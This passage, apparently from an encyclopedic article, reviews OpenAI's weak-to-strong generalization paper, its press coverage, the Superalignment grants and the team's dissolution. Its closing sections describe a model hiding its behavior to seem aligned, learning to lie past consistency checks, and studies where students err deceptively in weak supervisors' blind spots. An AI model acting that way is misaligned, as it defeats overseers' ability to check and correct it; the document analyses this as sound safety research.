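The misunderstanding also changes what the confidence loss appears to do. SiliconANGLE presented the loss as OpenAI's answer to the problem of wrongly blocked output and quoted the blog post's explanation that it lets the strong model disagree with its supervisor. If the small model were a guard, the loss would be an alarming safety measure, because it would let the strong model overrule its guard. In the experiment, the loss only affects how closely the strong model copies the small model's flawed labels during training.

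Readers commenting on Slashdot's excerpt ran into the same ambiguity. One compared the experiment to asking "the dumb person to guess first" and then having the smart one guess based on that, which the reader thought was backwards for a system in which a lesser AI monitors a more powerful one. The reader described the experiment accurately and was right that it isn't monitoring. Another objected that a model more intelligent than humans could easily jailbreak the small model supervising it, meaning that it would trick its way past the restrictions. That objection would be reasonable if the small model were acting as a guard, but it only supplied training labels.

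Two outlets also adapted the paper's school analogy differently. Heaven described the experiment as a third grader teaching a twelfth grader to do a task. This fits the researchers' idea of elicitation well, because a twelfth grader already knows most of what the task requires. DailyAI instead imagined a third grader teaching "a really smart kid some math", who then does twelfth-grade math. In that version, the student learns something new from a teacher who doesn't know it.

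### Claims about human training

Gizmodo made the most serious factual error in the coverage when it wrote that training large models with smaller ones produced "a higher level of accuracy in multiple circumstances, compared to human training". Its Australian edition carried the same sentence.

Burns and colleagues made no such comparison. The closest evidence comes from reward modeling, where the ceiling model learned from human choices. That evidence contradicts Gizmodo, because students trained on a small model's predictions usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

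Gizmodo may have been misled by the analogy, in which the supervisor stands in for a human. The researchers found that students outperform their supervisors, and a reader could take that to mean that the method outperforms training by humans. OpenAI did not claim this in its texts. The error matters because it implies that OpenAI already had a better way to train models like ChatGPT than human feedback, when its results were weakest on the data used for that purpose.

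In a later analysis, SiliconANGLE overstated the researchers' concerns. It wrote that they had concluded that "humans clearly won't be able to control" superintelligence. They had warned only that naive forms of human supervision could scale poorly, and they were looking for better ones.

DailyAI stayed closer to the paper. It explained that GPT-4 had learned some of its supervisor's mistakes, and said this "seems to indicate" that human training would keep a superintelligent AI from reaching its full potential. The inference is fair, but it made the problem sound like lost performance. The researchers were more concerned that people would not know how a model behaves on tasks they cannot check.

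### Headlines and verdicts

Two of the headlines greatly overstated what the experiments had shown. One, in Gizmodo, was "Ilya Sutskever's Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI", and the line below it called the paper "groundbreaking". The word "control" came from OpenAI's blog post, but Gizmodo added "built tools". OpenAI had released code for repeating the experiments, which is a research tool but doesn't control anything superhuman.

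Gizmodo's article was more careful than its headline. It said that OpenAI "is developing" tools, and stressed that the company did not consider the work a "solution" to superalignment, "merely a promising framework". People who read only the headline would see a claim that the article expressly withdraws.

BGR's headline said that OpenAI's plan "Might Actually Work". The word "actually" suggests that new evidence has made success more likely, though "might" commits BGR to very little. The article's evidence is the passage from MIT Technology Review, which begins by saying that the results were mixed. BGR also told readers that there was no guarantee of success, that the work was "all theoretical", and that a superintelligence might hide its true intentions. The headline's optimism came from BGR, though the article did call the first results "promising", the word OpenAI had used in its blog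 post.

Tech.co put "Mixed Results" in its headline, although O'Sullivan began the article by announcing "a small breakthrough". She kept several of the researchers' caveats, writing that the test suggested the same effect "may" occur when people supervise superintelligent AI, and that it didn't guarantee the stronger model would "behave perfectly under supervision". She also explained elicitation well, as a case where a model already has implicit knowledge of a task and can do it correctly despite poor instructions.

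Heaven used the word "mixed" in MIT Technology Review before Tech.co did, and BGR and SiliconANGLE used it too. MIT Technology Review was therefore probably the source of both the most common error in the coverage and the most common caveat.

The Decoder, a German-based AI news site, avoided a verdict in its headline, *OpenAI's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 in a glimpse into the future of AGI*. The headline misnames the supervisor but otherwise describes an event that took place. The article's opening line, however, presents the work as OpenAI's "first results on controlling future superhuman AI systems", although the results concerned GPT-4 and smaller models. The opening of OpenAI's blog post had also blurred the distinction between existing models and future superhuman ones.

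### How Sutskever's position shaped the coverage

The paper appeared about two weeks after Altman's return, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Sutskever would stay. Some outlets treated this uncertainty as the main story. Gizmodo put Sutskever's name first in the headline and devoted three of its article's ten paragraphs to his standing in the company. Only one paragraph described the experiment's findings, and it included the false comparison with human training.

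BGR opened with the attempt to remove Altman and treated the paper as a hopeful sign that Sutskever was continuing his work. The writer added that "as a regular ChatGPT user" he hoped Sutskever was still just as involved. BGR mentioned, citing WIRED, that Sutskever had not been available for comment.

SiliconANGLE discussed Twitter posts suggesting that OpenAI had not credited Ilya Sutskever. It speculated that the company might have added his name only later, then concluded that "he's clearly involved". A simpler explanation is that people had checked the blog post's author list, which does not include him.

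A name on a paper is weak evidence that someone is still at work. Kahn's sources later said that Sutskever was not, so BGR and SiliconANGLE seem to have been too confident that he was.

MIT Technology Review quoted Sutskever, but from an interview in September, before the board fight. He said then that he was working on superalignment "for my own self-interest" and that it was "obviously important" for no superintelligence to go rogue. O'Sullivan wrote in December that Sutskever had "recently" called the concern obvious, which could make readers think he had spoken since the board fight.

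The crisis also led reporters to look for news about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In November, rumors had circulated that OpenAI was close to building it. Gizmodo mentioned those rumors and wrote that the paper showed OpenAI was "actively building tools to control an AGI", but left open whether an AGI existed. O'Sullivan mentioned another rumor, that disputes over AI safety were the real reason for Altman's removal. The paper had no bearing on either rumor, and the most capable model in it, GPT-4, was already on the market.

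The outlets that ignored the crisis covered the research at greater length, though not always more accurately. The Decoder explained the confidence loss and did not mention Sutskever. SiliconANGLE's first report named him only as one of the team's leaders, but it wrongly described the small model as a filter.

### Which limits reached readers

| Report | Result it gave | Limits it reported |
|---|---|---|
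| MIT Technology Review | "20% to 70% better" than GPT-2 | Weaker on chess; far below GPT-4's own ability; needs more work |
| Gizmodo | More accurate than human training | Not a "solution" |
| BGR | MIT Technology Review's figures | Mixed results, weaker on chess; success not guaranteed |
| O'Sullivan | "20-70% better" than GPT-2 | Far below GPT-4's potential; good behavior not guaranteed |
| SiliconANGLE, 14 December | "Most of GPT-4's capabilities" | Some loss of quality |
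| SiliconANGLE, 18 December | "20% to 70% better" than GPT-2 | Weaker on "other tests"; some of GPT-4's ability still locked away |
| The Decoder | Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Proof of concept; RLHF hard to scale |
| DailyAI | Equivalent to GPT-3.5 | Student learns some of its supervisor's mistakes |
| PYMNTS | None | None specific to the experiment |

None of the nine reports mentioned that the confidence loss had failed on ChatGPT preference data. OpenAI had stated this plainly in its blog post but had not explained why it mattered. SiliconANGLE's later report came closest, listing reward modeling among the three kinds of task and saying that GPT-4 did less well outside the language tasks.

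The reports also left out the warning that future models might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's belief that the setup "captures some key difficulties" of the real problem, but omitted the blog post's preceding statement that "important disanalogies" remained.

The press covered the chess result better than OpenAI's blog post, which never mentions it. Heaven reported that GPT-4 had done less well on the puzzles, and BGR and Slashdot both quoted the passage. Heaven didn't mention the more worrying part of the result, that larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

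Reporters who relied on the blog post tended to repeat its broadest wording. In its first report, SiliconANGLE reproduced the sentence about eliciting "most of GPT-4's capabilities" without saying that the result came from language tasks. The blog post's opening paragraph also leaves this out, so the overstatement was OpenAI's. The Decoder and DailyAI also presented the comparison with GPT-3.5 as though it applied to the model's abilities in general. The Decoder introduced that omission itself, because the passage that places the model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 does specify language tasks. PYMNTS seems to have used the blog post too, since it attributed to the paper a sentence from the post about superintelligence arriving within ten years.

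The Decoder gave the fullest account of the methods but was too harsh on the simpler ones. It wrote that without the confidence loss, the results were not "even close to that of GPT-3", although naively fine-tuning GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It also compared the best result with a version of GPT-4 trained with fine-tuning and RLHF, whereas the researchers' ceiling was GPT-4 fine-tuned on the correct answers to each task, without RLHF.

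DailyAI did not mention the confidence loss. It presented bootstrapping as the researchers' suggestion for closing the remaining gap, but did not say that bootstrapping had helped mainly on chess. The blog post had been similarly vague.

Only The Decoder reported the warning about RLHF as one of the study's findings. Gizmodo, BGR and SiliconANGLE wrote that human feedback would not be enough for superhuman models, but they treated this as a known problem and the experiment as OpenAI's proposed solution. The researchers also meant the experiment to be evidence of the problem.

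## The $10 million grant program announced with the paper

On the day it released the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI. It ran the program, called Superalignment Fast Grants, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Weak-to-strong generalization was first on the program's list of research topics, so OpenAI presented the result along with an offer to fund more work on it.

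### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI offered two kinds of award in its announcement of the program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing power and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was actively looking for people new to the subject. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and the company promised to reply within four weeks.

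OpenAI named three main research directions. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, where it asked whether researchers could "understand and control" how strong models generalize from weak supervision. The second was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where it asked whether researchers could use it to build a lie detector for AI. The third was scalable oversight, which had been part of the team's plan since July. OpenAI also welcomed proposals on honesty, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, resistance to hostile inputs, and ways of testing models.

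The announcement includes none of the paper's results. Someone who read only about the grants would have seen weak-to-strong generalization as an open question.

### From prizes to grants

Burns had described a different package when he previewed the paper a few days earlier. He said OpenAI would give more than $2 million in prizes over the next year for the best work on the paper, and another $7 million in grants for weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment. According to a note above the published transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and put that money into the Fast Grants instead. The two sums total a little over $9 million, so the rest of the $10 million was either new money or rounding.

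The note includes no reason for the change, but the change affected how the money could be used. Under the plan Burns described, more than a fifth of the total would have gone to work building on this one paper. In the final program, OpenAI announced no reserved share for any direction. Prizes would also have paid people after they had results, and a contest might well have encouraged entrants to focus on raising performance gap recovered (PGR), the score already defined in the paper. A grant can also fund research into whether PGR measures the right thing.

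### Who paid

OpenAI did not publish how much of the $10 million came from Eric Schmidt. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his personal website, For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support" but gave no figures. The only specific claim is in a comment on Yadav's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who fund and study AI safety. The commenter wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and running the program.

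The commenter cited no source, so the split is unknown. If the comment is right, OpenAI contributed $5 million at most. Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay Researchers To Make Superintelligent AI Systems Safe* named only OpenAI as the funder.

### "Solvable", with "low-hanging fruit"

OpenAI's description of the problem in the grant announcement begins with the paper's warning that methods relying on human supervision, such as RLHF, "may no longer be sufficient" for superhuman systems. The company also reused the paper's example of a million lines of code. Aschenbrenner drew a sharper contrast on Twitter, writing that RLHF "works great for today's models" but that future ones would need new approaches. The experiments offer some support for the worry about future models, but they did not test how well RLHF was working on the models of 2023.

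The company then called the problem "one of the most important unsolved technical problems in the world" and "solvable with a concerted effort". Its page for applicants, also titled *Superalignment Fast Grants*, called it "a solvable machine learning problem". Both are statements of belief, and the only support in the announcement is that there are many promising approaches. The paper could have added little, because it showed that simple techniques raise scores on some tasks with known answers, which is far from showing that a solution exists for superhuman models.

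Jan Leike, whom OpenAI lists among the contributors to the grant announcement, was less sure in his newsletter that month, where he allowed that aligning superintelligence might be "fundamentally impossible". He could consistently have thought that a solution was likely and that failure was possible, but applicants who read only OpenAI's pages saw only the view that a solution was likely.

The phrase "low-hanging fruit" is easier to defend. Burns had used it in his talk for ideas that researchers could borrow from neighboring fields, such as work on making models robust to unusual data. Adding a single training term had already substantially raised the median PGR on language tasks, so it was reasonable to expect other easy improvements. There was less reason to expect them on preference data, where even the team's best methods had done poorly.

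OpenAI also told applicants that "we will need new breakthroughs", which seems at odds with its talk of low-hanging fruit. Both claims can be true if the first gains are easy and the later ones are hard, but then early progress would be weak evidence that anyone is close to a solution. OpenAI obscured this distinction by writing that researchers could "make major progress on this problem today". On Twitter, where IBTimes UK found the announcement, the company mentioned the low-hanging fruit along with a promise that newcomers could make "enormous contributions". It did not mention breakthroughs in the passage IBTimes UK quotes.

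### An invitation and an admission

Announcing the grants alongside the first paper made the research direction look ready for many more researchers. On the same day, a graduate student could find a setup, code, a score to improve and a possible $150,000. The student could naturally conclude that OpenAI had settled how to study the problem and now needed people to raise the scores. Burns encouraged a similar impression in his talk, where he said the situation was not that the team had no idea what to do, but that "we need more people working on this". He also said that the setup itself needed improving, which OpenAI left out of the grant announcement.

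The offer can be read more simply as an admission that OpenAI had no solution, since the company called the problem unsolved while asking outsiders for help. The topics it offered to fund included lie detectors and AI-assisted oversight, which it would have had little reason to support if it had believed that weak-to-strong training was enough.

The text better supports the plainer reading, which is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI used the grants to present superhuman alignment as nearly solved. But OpenAI could admit that the problem was unsolved and still exaggerate how tractable it was. Calling it "solvable" went further than the experiments did, and the grants brought that claim to more researchers. Some of the enthusiasm was also needed to recruit applicants, since few people apply to work on a problem that the funder describes as hopeless.

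### Who received the money

OpenAI received about 2,700 proposals and funded 50, according to Clayton, writing for the University of Virginia's engineering school. That is an acceptance rate of 1.9%, which matches the "below 2%" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*. Both universities probably got their figures from OpenAI.

If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on those 50 proposals, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range. Five grants at the $2 million maximum would have used up the whole fund. Even if every applicant had asked for only $100,000, the requests would have totaled $270 million. The call for new researchers drew many applicants, but the totals don't show how many of them, or how many of the winners, were new to alignment.

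Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, received $200,000 from the program for a project closely related to the question in OpenAI's paper. Clayton reports that Meng planned to test ways of training AI on incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labeled data, compare training data made by people with data made by AI, and study how training should change as human knowledge does. The comparison between people and AI matters for the paper's analogy because OpenAI had used a small model's errors as a substitute for human ones.

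The Oxford grant went to a team led by Philip Torr, with Christian Schroeder de Witt and Ani Calinescu, to fund the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff. Venhoff's subject was mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a model reaches its output. Two recipients out of 50 are too few to show how OpenAI divided the money between weak-to-strong generalization and other topics.

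OpenAI had also told WIRED that it would hold a conference on superalignment. It is unclear whether the conference took place. OpenAI doesn't mention it on its two grant pages, and the team that would naturally have hosted it no longer existed by mid-2024.

### The end of the Superalignment team

If OpenAI kept to its four-week schedule, applicants heard back by the middle of March 2024. Two months later, the team behind the program no longer existed. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May and expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned within days and criticized the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported on 17 May that he wrote he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking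 point". He thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was moving the members into its wider research to help it reach its safety goals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. About 25 people were left to reassign, according to Kahn.

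Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post, saying they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on working out in theory how to make later, more powerful models safe. Weak-to-strong generalization fit neither category neatly, because it was experimental work meant solely to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

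Sutskever continued to pursue the goal at Safe Superintelligence, a company he founded in June with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, quotes the founders describing safe superintelligence as "the most important technical problem of our time". OpenAI had used much the same language to recruit applicants for its grants.

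The grants continued after OpenAI dissolved the team that had written the paper and invited others to extend it. Oxford announced its award in November 2024, six months after the dissolution.

### Whether the team got its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the project, the largest resource it had promised, but there is strong evidence that the team never received it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than that share through the company's ordinary quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

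Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Hetzner reported that Leike had accused OpenAI of breaking its 20% pledge, but in the posts that Kahn quotes, Leike complained of a shortage and did not mention the pledge.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another said the team had been short of it from the start.

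In an investigation, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to an April 2026 summary in the newsletter Tech Brew.

Whether OpenAI broke its word depends partly on what the pledge meant, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team what it meant. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth. Under that last reading, which is generous to OpenAI, the New Yorker's figure would have been on schedule in May 2024. Once OpenAI dissolved the team, the team could no longer receive the remainder. OpenAI could still have kept the pledge by spending the computing power on alignment work elsewhere in the company, but it would have had to show that it did.

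One source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Several outside groups repeated the experiments with small public models, but the best-known result depended on training GPT-4. OpenAI's team was best placed to follow up that result, but it was short of computing power, and OpenAI later broke it up.

Kahn's article criticized OpenAI but also overstated the paper's results. It described the experiments as "successfully getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one", although the small model had only supplied training labels. The word "control" came from OpenAI's blog post, which was still influencing descriptions of the work five months later.

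### OpenAI's later outside funding

OpenAI funded independent alignment research again in February 2026, when it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it was committing $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If the forum commenter was right about Schmidt's share in 2023, this was more than OpenAI had put into the Fast Grants.

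This time OpenAI did not choose the topics or the winners. It wrote that its money would not influence the existing selection process and would only let the fund support more projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 won funding. Applicants were about four times as likely to succeed as in the Fast Grants. The fund reached £27 million, with about a fifth coming from OpenAI. According to The Alignment Project, the first round awarded more than that total, which works out at roughly £450,000 per project.

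Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, also backed the Alignment Project from its launch in July 2025. By then, the nonprofit had given more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety program, as much as the whole Fast Grants program had offered.

OpenAI's language had also changed by 2026, when it wrote that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and that outside research should be useful even if the dominant methods turn out not to scale as expected. It did not call the problem solvable, promise low-hanging fruit or mention weak-to-strong generalization. The change in tone may reflect the occasion as much as any loss of confidence, because OpenAI was donating to somebody else's fund and had less need to excite applicants. OpenAI also acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier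 models and a lot of computing power, which was already true of weak-to-strong experiments at GPT-4's scale in 2023.

The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, may give much larger sums, but it is not clear how much will reach alignment research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for ways of reducing AI's risks, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In October 2026, the foundation's website described the resilience program as support for "practical technical solutions", which could include much besides the problem the Fast Grants were meant to solve.

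## Whether the presentation was misleading: critics and defenders

Critics in December 2023 charged that the science was weak, that OpenAI claimed more than it had found, and that the company was using safety research to reassure the public. These three charges need separate evidence, because researchers can describe an unsurprising result honestly and sound research can still help a company's image. Critics often made more than one of them. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, called the paper underwhelming and said that "safety-washing" would not be an unreasonable name for it.

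### Whether the result was obvious

Burns and colleagues had written that it was not obvious why a student should outperform its supervisor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, disagreed in an exchange with Leike that Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter. After Leike confirmed that the students were already pretrained, Yudkowsky wrote that he considered the result obvious and was "reasonably sure" he would have said so in advance.

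He argued that a student can't learn random mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gives the right answer 70% of the time and errs at random. The student learns to assign the right answer a probability of about 70%. When it has to choose, it picks the more probable answer, so it could be right every time.

Yudkowsky granted that the size of the improvement was hard to predict. Burns and colleagues showed in an appendix that it depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. They made several sets of labels with the same number of errors. In one set the errors were random, and in others they fell on the longest questions, the shortest, or those hardest for the ceiling model. The students' results varied widely. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training, but those trained on errors in the longest questions learned the errors quickly.

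Real supervisors did not make random errors, and in chess, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap. Yudkowsky's argument therefore explains why improvement was likely, but only an experiment could show how large it would be.

Mowshowitz called the paper "welcome, but I was underwhelmed". After asking around, he concluded that the results were not impressive and should not change anyone's views much. He thought the paper was instead meant to give a practical example of an idea that people had described only in the abstract, so that others could do something more exciting with it. He was content for the paper to exist, provided people did not "treat it as something that it is not".

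Defenders made much the same case more warmly. Leo Gao, one of the primary authors, argued that the setup removes one major disanalogy in earlier work, where the supervisor was more capable than the model. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, welcomed the paper, though he had some connection to it. The acknowledgments thank him for comments on a draft, and Burns credits him with "many formative discussions". Thilo Hagendorff, an alignment researcher at the University of Stuttgart, had several objections but was pleased to see OpenAI move from speculation to experiment. He told MIT Technology Review, in the article that AIPressRoom reprints, "I applaud OpenAI for their effort."

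The main argument for the experiment is that researchers could measure little before it. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier researchers had either used theory and toy problems to study the supervision of superhuman models, or studied people supervising existing models, which avoids the main difficulty. The new setup works with any two models of different ability and requires no human participants, so researchers can quickly find out that an idea is wrong. Mowshowitz also valued this. He doubted that the techniques would work where it mattered, but expected well-designed experiments to reveal the failures.

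Calling this first experiment "underwhelming" is fair but not very damaging. A more damaging criticism would be that it measured the wrong thing.

### Whether people would be better supervisors

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, doubted the analogy because people can often check results for themselves. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether the repaired car runs, but the small model in OpenAI's experiment labeled each item from the text alone, with no test results, explanations or later outcomes to draw on.

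If Lee is right, the experiment makes supervision look harder than it will be. The two disanalogies the researchers stressed, imitation of human errors and leakage from pretraining, would make it look easier. Leike also thought people would have an advantage because checking work is often easier than doing it. Mowshowitz thought this assumption was wrong, though he admitted he had not worked out how to argue this convincingly.

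Lee's objection is strong for tasks whose results are quick and visible, but weaker for the tasks that worried OpenAI. A car can start and still have a brake line that will fail in a month, and a million lines of code can do everything the user asked and still contain a hidden security flaw.

Hagendorff had the opposite complaint, that GPT-2 might be "too dumb to be a good teacher", in the article's paraphrase, because it gives nonsensical responses to anything slightly complex. He wanted to know what would happen with GPT-3. The researchers had partly answered this. Their supervisors only had to choose between two answers on a task they had trained for, not write responses. The team also tried supervisors of many sizes, and on language tasks, larger supervisors led to higher scores.

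### Ability and intention

The main objection is that performance gap recovered (PGR) cannot distinguish a student model that training has made do what its supervisors want from one that answers correctly because it expects somebody to check. PGR compares accuracy on tasks with known answers, so if both models give the same correct answers, both can reach a PGR of 1, even though the second would behave differently if nobody could check.

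In a footnote, Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes to be true, and truthfulness as whether what it reports is true. Accuracy measures truthfulness, so a model loses points for sincere mistakes but not for correct answers it doesn't believe.

In existing models, too, more knowledge of ethics does not always come with better conduct. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared scores on safety tests with general ability across 26 chat models. More capable models did better on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations (a rank correlation of 82.2%). But they did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers (−66.8%).

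The researchers reply that they measured ability on purpose. They argue that if a model can write complicated code, it "should intuitively also know" whether the code follows the user's instructions, so supervisors only have to elicit that judgment. Judging whether an action is safe is also an ability, and if people could elicit it reliably, they could use it to train or monitor other models. On Twitter, Leike gave the similar examples of judging whether a statement is true and whether code is buggy, and called eliciting such judgments "pretty central to aligning superhuman models".

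This is a serious reply, and one of the paper's side experiments supports part of it. On some of the language tasks, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the models' internal features to see how easily it could predict the right answer.

| What the researchers did | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fitted a classifier, with correct labels, to the untouched model | 72% |
| Fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then fitted a classifier with correct labels | 78% |
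| Fine-tuned the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. The 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than the students' own accuracy after naive fine-tuning, so their internal features contained information missing from their answers, as the reply requires. But the researchers needed correct labels to extract that information, and people supervising a superhuman model would not have them.

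The reply also assumes that a model capable of producing something has a usable judgment about whether the output is safe or is what the user wanted. That is plausible for instructions and bugs, which people have written about at length, but less certain for consequences no one has thought of.

Another assumption is that the labels will lead the model to the right judgment rather than to a similar one. Mowshowitz doubted this. He thought a model could learn the concept of truth from questions whose answers people are certain of, if nothing else could explain why those answers were approved. But if the labels contained even a few errors, he expected the model to learn something closer to "what the grading system think is right when it sees it". The two concepts would agree on familiar questions but diverge on new ones, and he did not expect the model to correct the divergence.

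Weak-to-strong training cannot come close to meeting that standard, because it starts with flawed labels. In the language experiments, GPT-4 often gave the right answer where its supervisor's label was wrong, which suggests that Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about some kinds of error. But he was writing about human graders, and a model trained on human text could predict their errors far better than GPT-4 could predict a small model's.

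Finally, the reply depends on a model sharing its judgment when asked. In their alignment plan, Burns and colleagues openly assume that the pretrained model has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. Their answer to the question of intention therefore begins by assuming that the model's intentions are harmless.

### A model that hides its behavior

Hagendorff noted that the approach does not address a possibility Sutskever himself had raised, that a superintelligence might hide its true behavior and pretend to be aligned. He added that future models will probably have abilities their developers don't know about, and asked, "How can alignment work in these cases?"

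One possible answer is to test the method on difficult questions whose answers researchers have withheld. For example, they could train a model on string theory using labels from people who know little about it, then ask experts whether the model's answers are right. This would expose a model that had only learned to imitate its labelers, but not one that could detect which subjects people were able to check and behaved well only on those. Leike had a similar worry about developers having to trust a model on tasks that nobody can evaluate.

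Leike proposed adding consistency checks until lying became too difficult. Mowshowitz agreed that each check would catch more lies, but pointed out that repeated checking also selects for models that pass without being truthful. He compared this to constantly testing people for inconsistency. They learn something close to honesty at first, but if the testing continues, they learn to lie in ways the tests miss.

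A benchmark score does not settle this dispute. Burns and colleagues write that people will need an "extremely high degree of trust" in methods for superhuman models, and that strong benchmark performance alone will not provide it. Hagendorff's case is therefore a gap they acknowledged in their research program. It is evidence of misleading presentation only where OpenAI's wording suggested that the experiments had dealt with such a model.

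### Experiments on misleading a weak supervisor

Six months after OpenAI's paper, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether strong students might go wrong mainly where their supervisors could not notice. They had a weak model judge which of two replies was less harmful and trained a stronger student on its judgments. They then gave the student a competing goal, in one version by rewarding it for leaning toward the harmful reply and in another by adding 4,000 examples that taught it to be helpful.

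The competing goal made the student misjudge some items it would otherwise have judged correctly. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an item if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their "deception score" is the share of the student's new mistakes that were on items the strong model knew and the weak one did not.

With students of up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the scores on the reward-modeling task were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The scores rose as students became more capable and fell as supervisors did. In most cases the student still outperformed its supervisor overall, so average accuracy did not reveal the problem. Adding a model of intermediate size between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat, but training the student only on correct and confident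 labels did not.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, which is too strong because random mistakes can also produce a positive score. Suppose 30% of the items that the student had been getting right were known to it but not to its supervisor. If new mistakes fell on those items at random, the deception score would be 0.3. The researchers did find that, as students improved, the score grew faster than the set of items known only to the student, so the size of that set doesn't explain the whole trend.

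The version with the harmful reward has a plainer partial explanation in its arithmetic. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives the right answer on a training item, and α the strength of the reward. Once the student's own probability slips below 50%, the combined training loss pulls it toward

w ÷ (1 + α)

The main experiments set α to 0.5, so this value is below 50% whenever w is below 75%. The reward can therefore keep the student on a wrong answer only where the supervisor is less than 75% sure of the right one, which is how the researchers themselves define an item the supervisor does not know. The student's mistakes can concentrate on these items even if the student cannot tell which items its supervisor does not know.

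This can't account for everything, because Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other thresholds, with the helpfulness examples, and when the student saw only the supervisor's choices and not its probabilities. But those results still fit the simple explanation that a competing goal has most influence where the supervisor's lessons are weak, wrong or missing. The researchers acknowledge that the results without a competing goal are ambiguous, because the supervisor's wrong labels could have produced the same pattern.

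Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied confident mistakes without adding a competing goal. They counted the strong model's errors in which it gave the right reply a probability below 25% while the weak model gave it between 25% and 75%. They used Llama models and two sets of human preferences about safety, and varied whether each model learned through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

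| Preference data | Weak model's training | Share of errors, strong model fine-tuned | Share of errors, strong model trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RL | 4.0% | 7.3% |

In all four comparisons, RL raised the share of confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots. This matters for OpenAI's results because Burns and colleagues stopped before the RL stage. But the evidence is thin, and Osooli and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because it covers eight settings and one family of models.

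They also found that the share was highest where the strong model's confidence scores varied most (a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting). Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a model whose scores stay close to 50% can't make many confident mistakes. The measure has a practical advantage over PGR because it requires no ceiling model, but it still needs items that people have labeled reliably.

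Osooli and colleagues call these errors "blind-spot deception", but an honest, overconfident model would make them too. Both studies support a narrower worry than deception, that a student can beat its supervisor on average while its worst mistakes are concentrated where the supervisor can't help. Neither study shows a student that understood what its supervisor wanted and planned to conceal its behavior.

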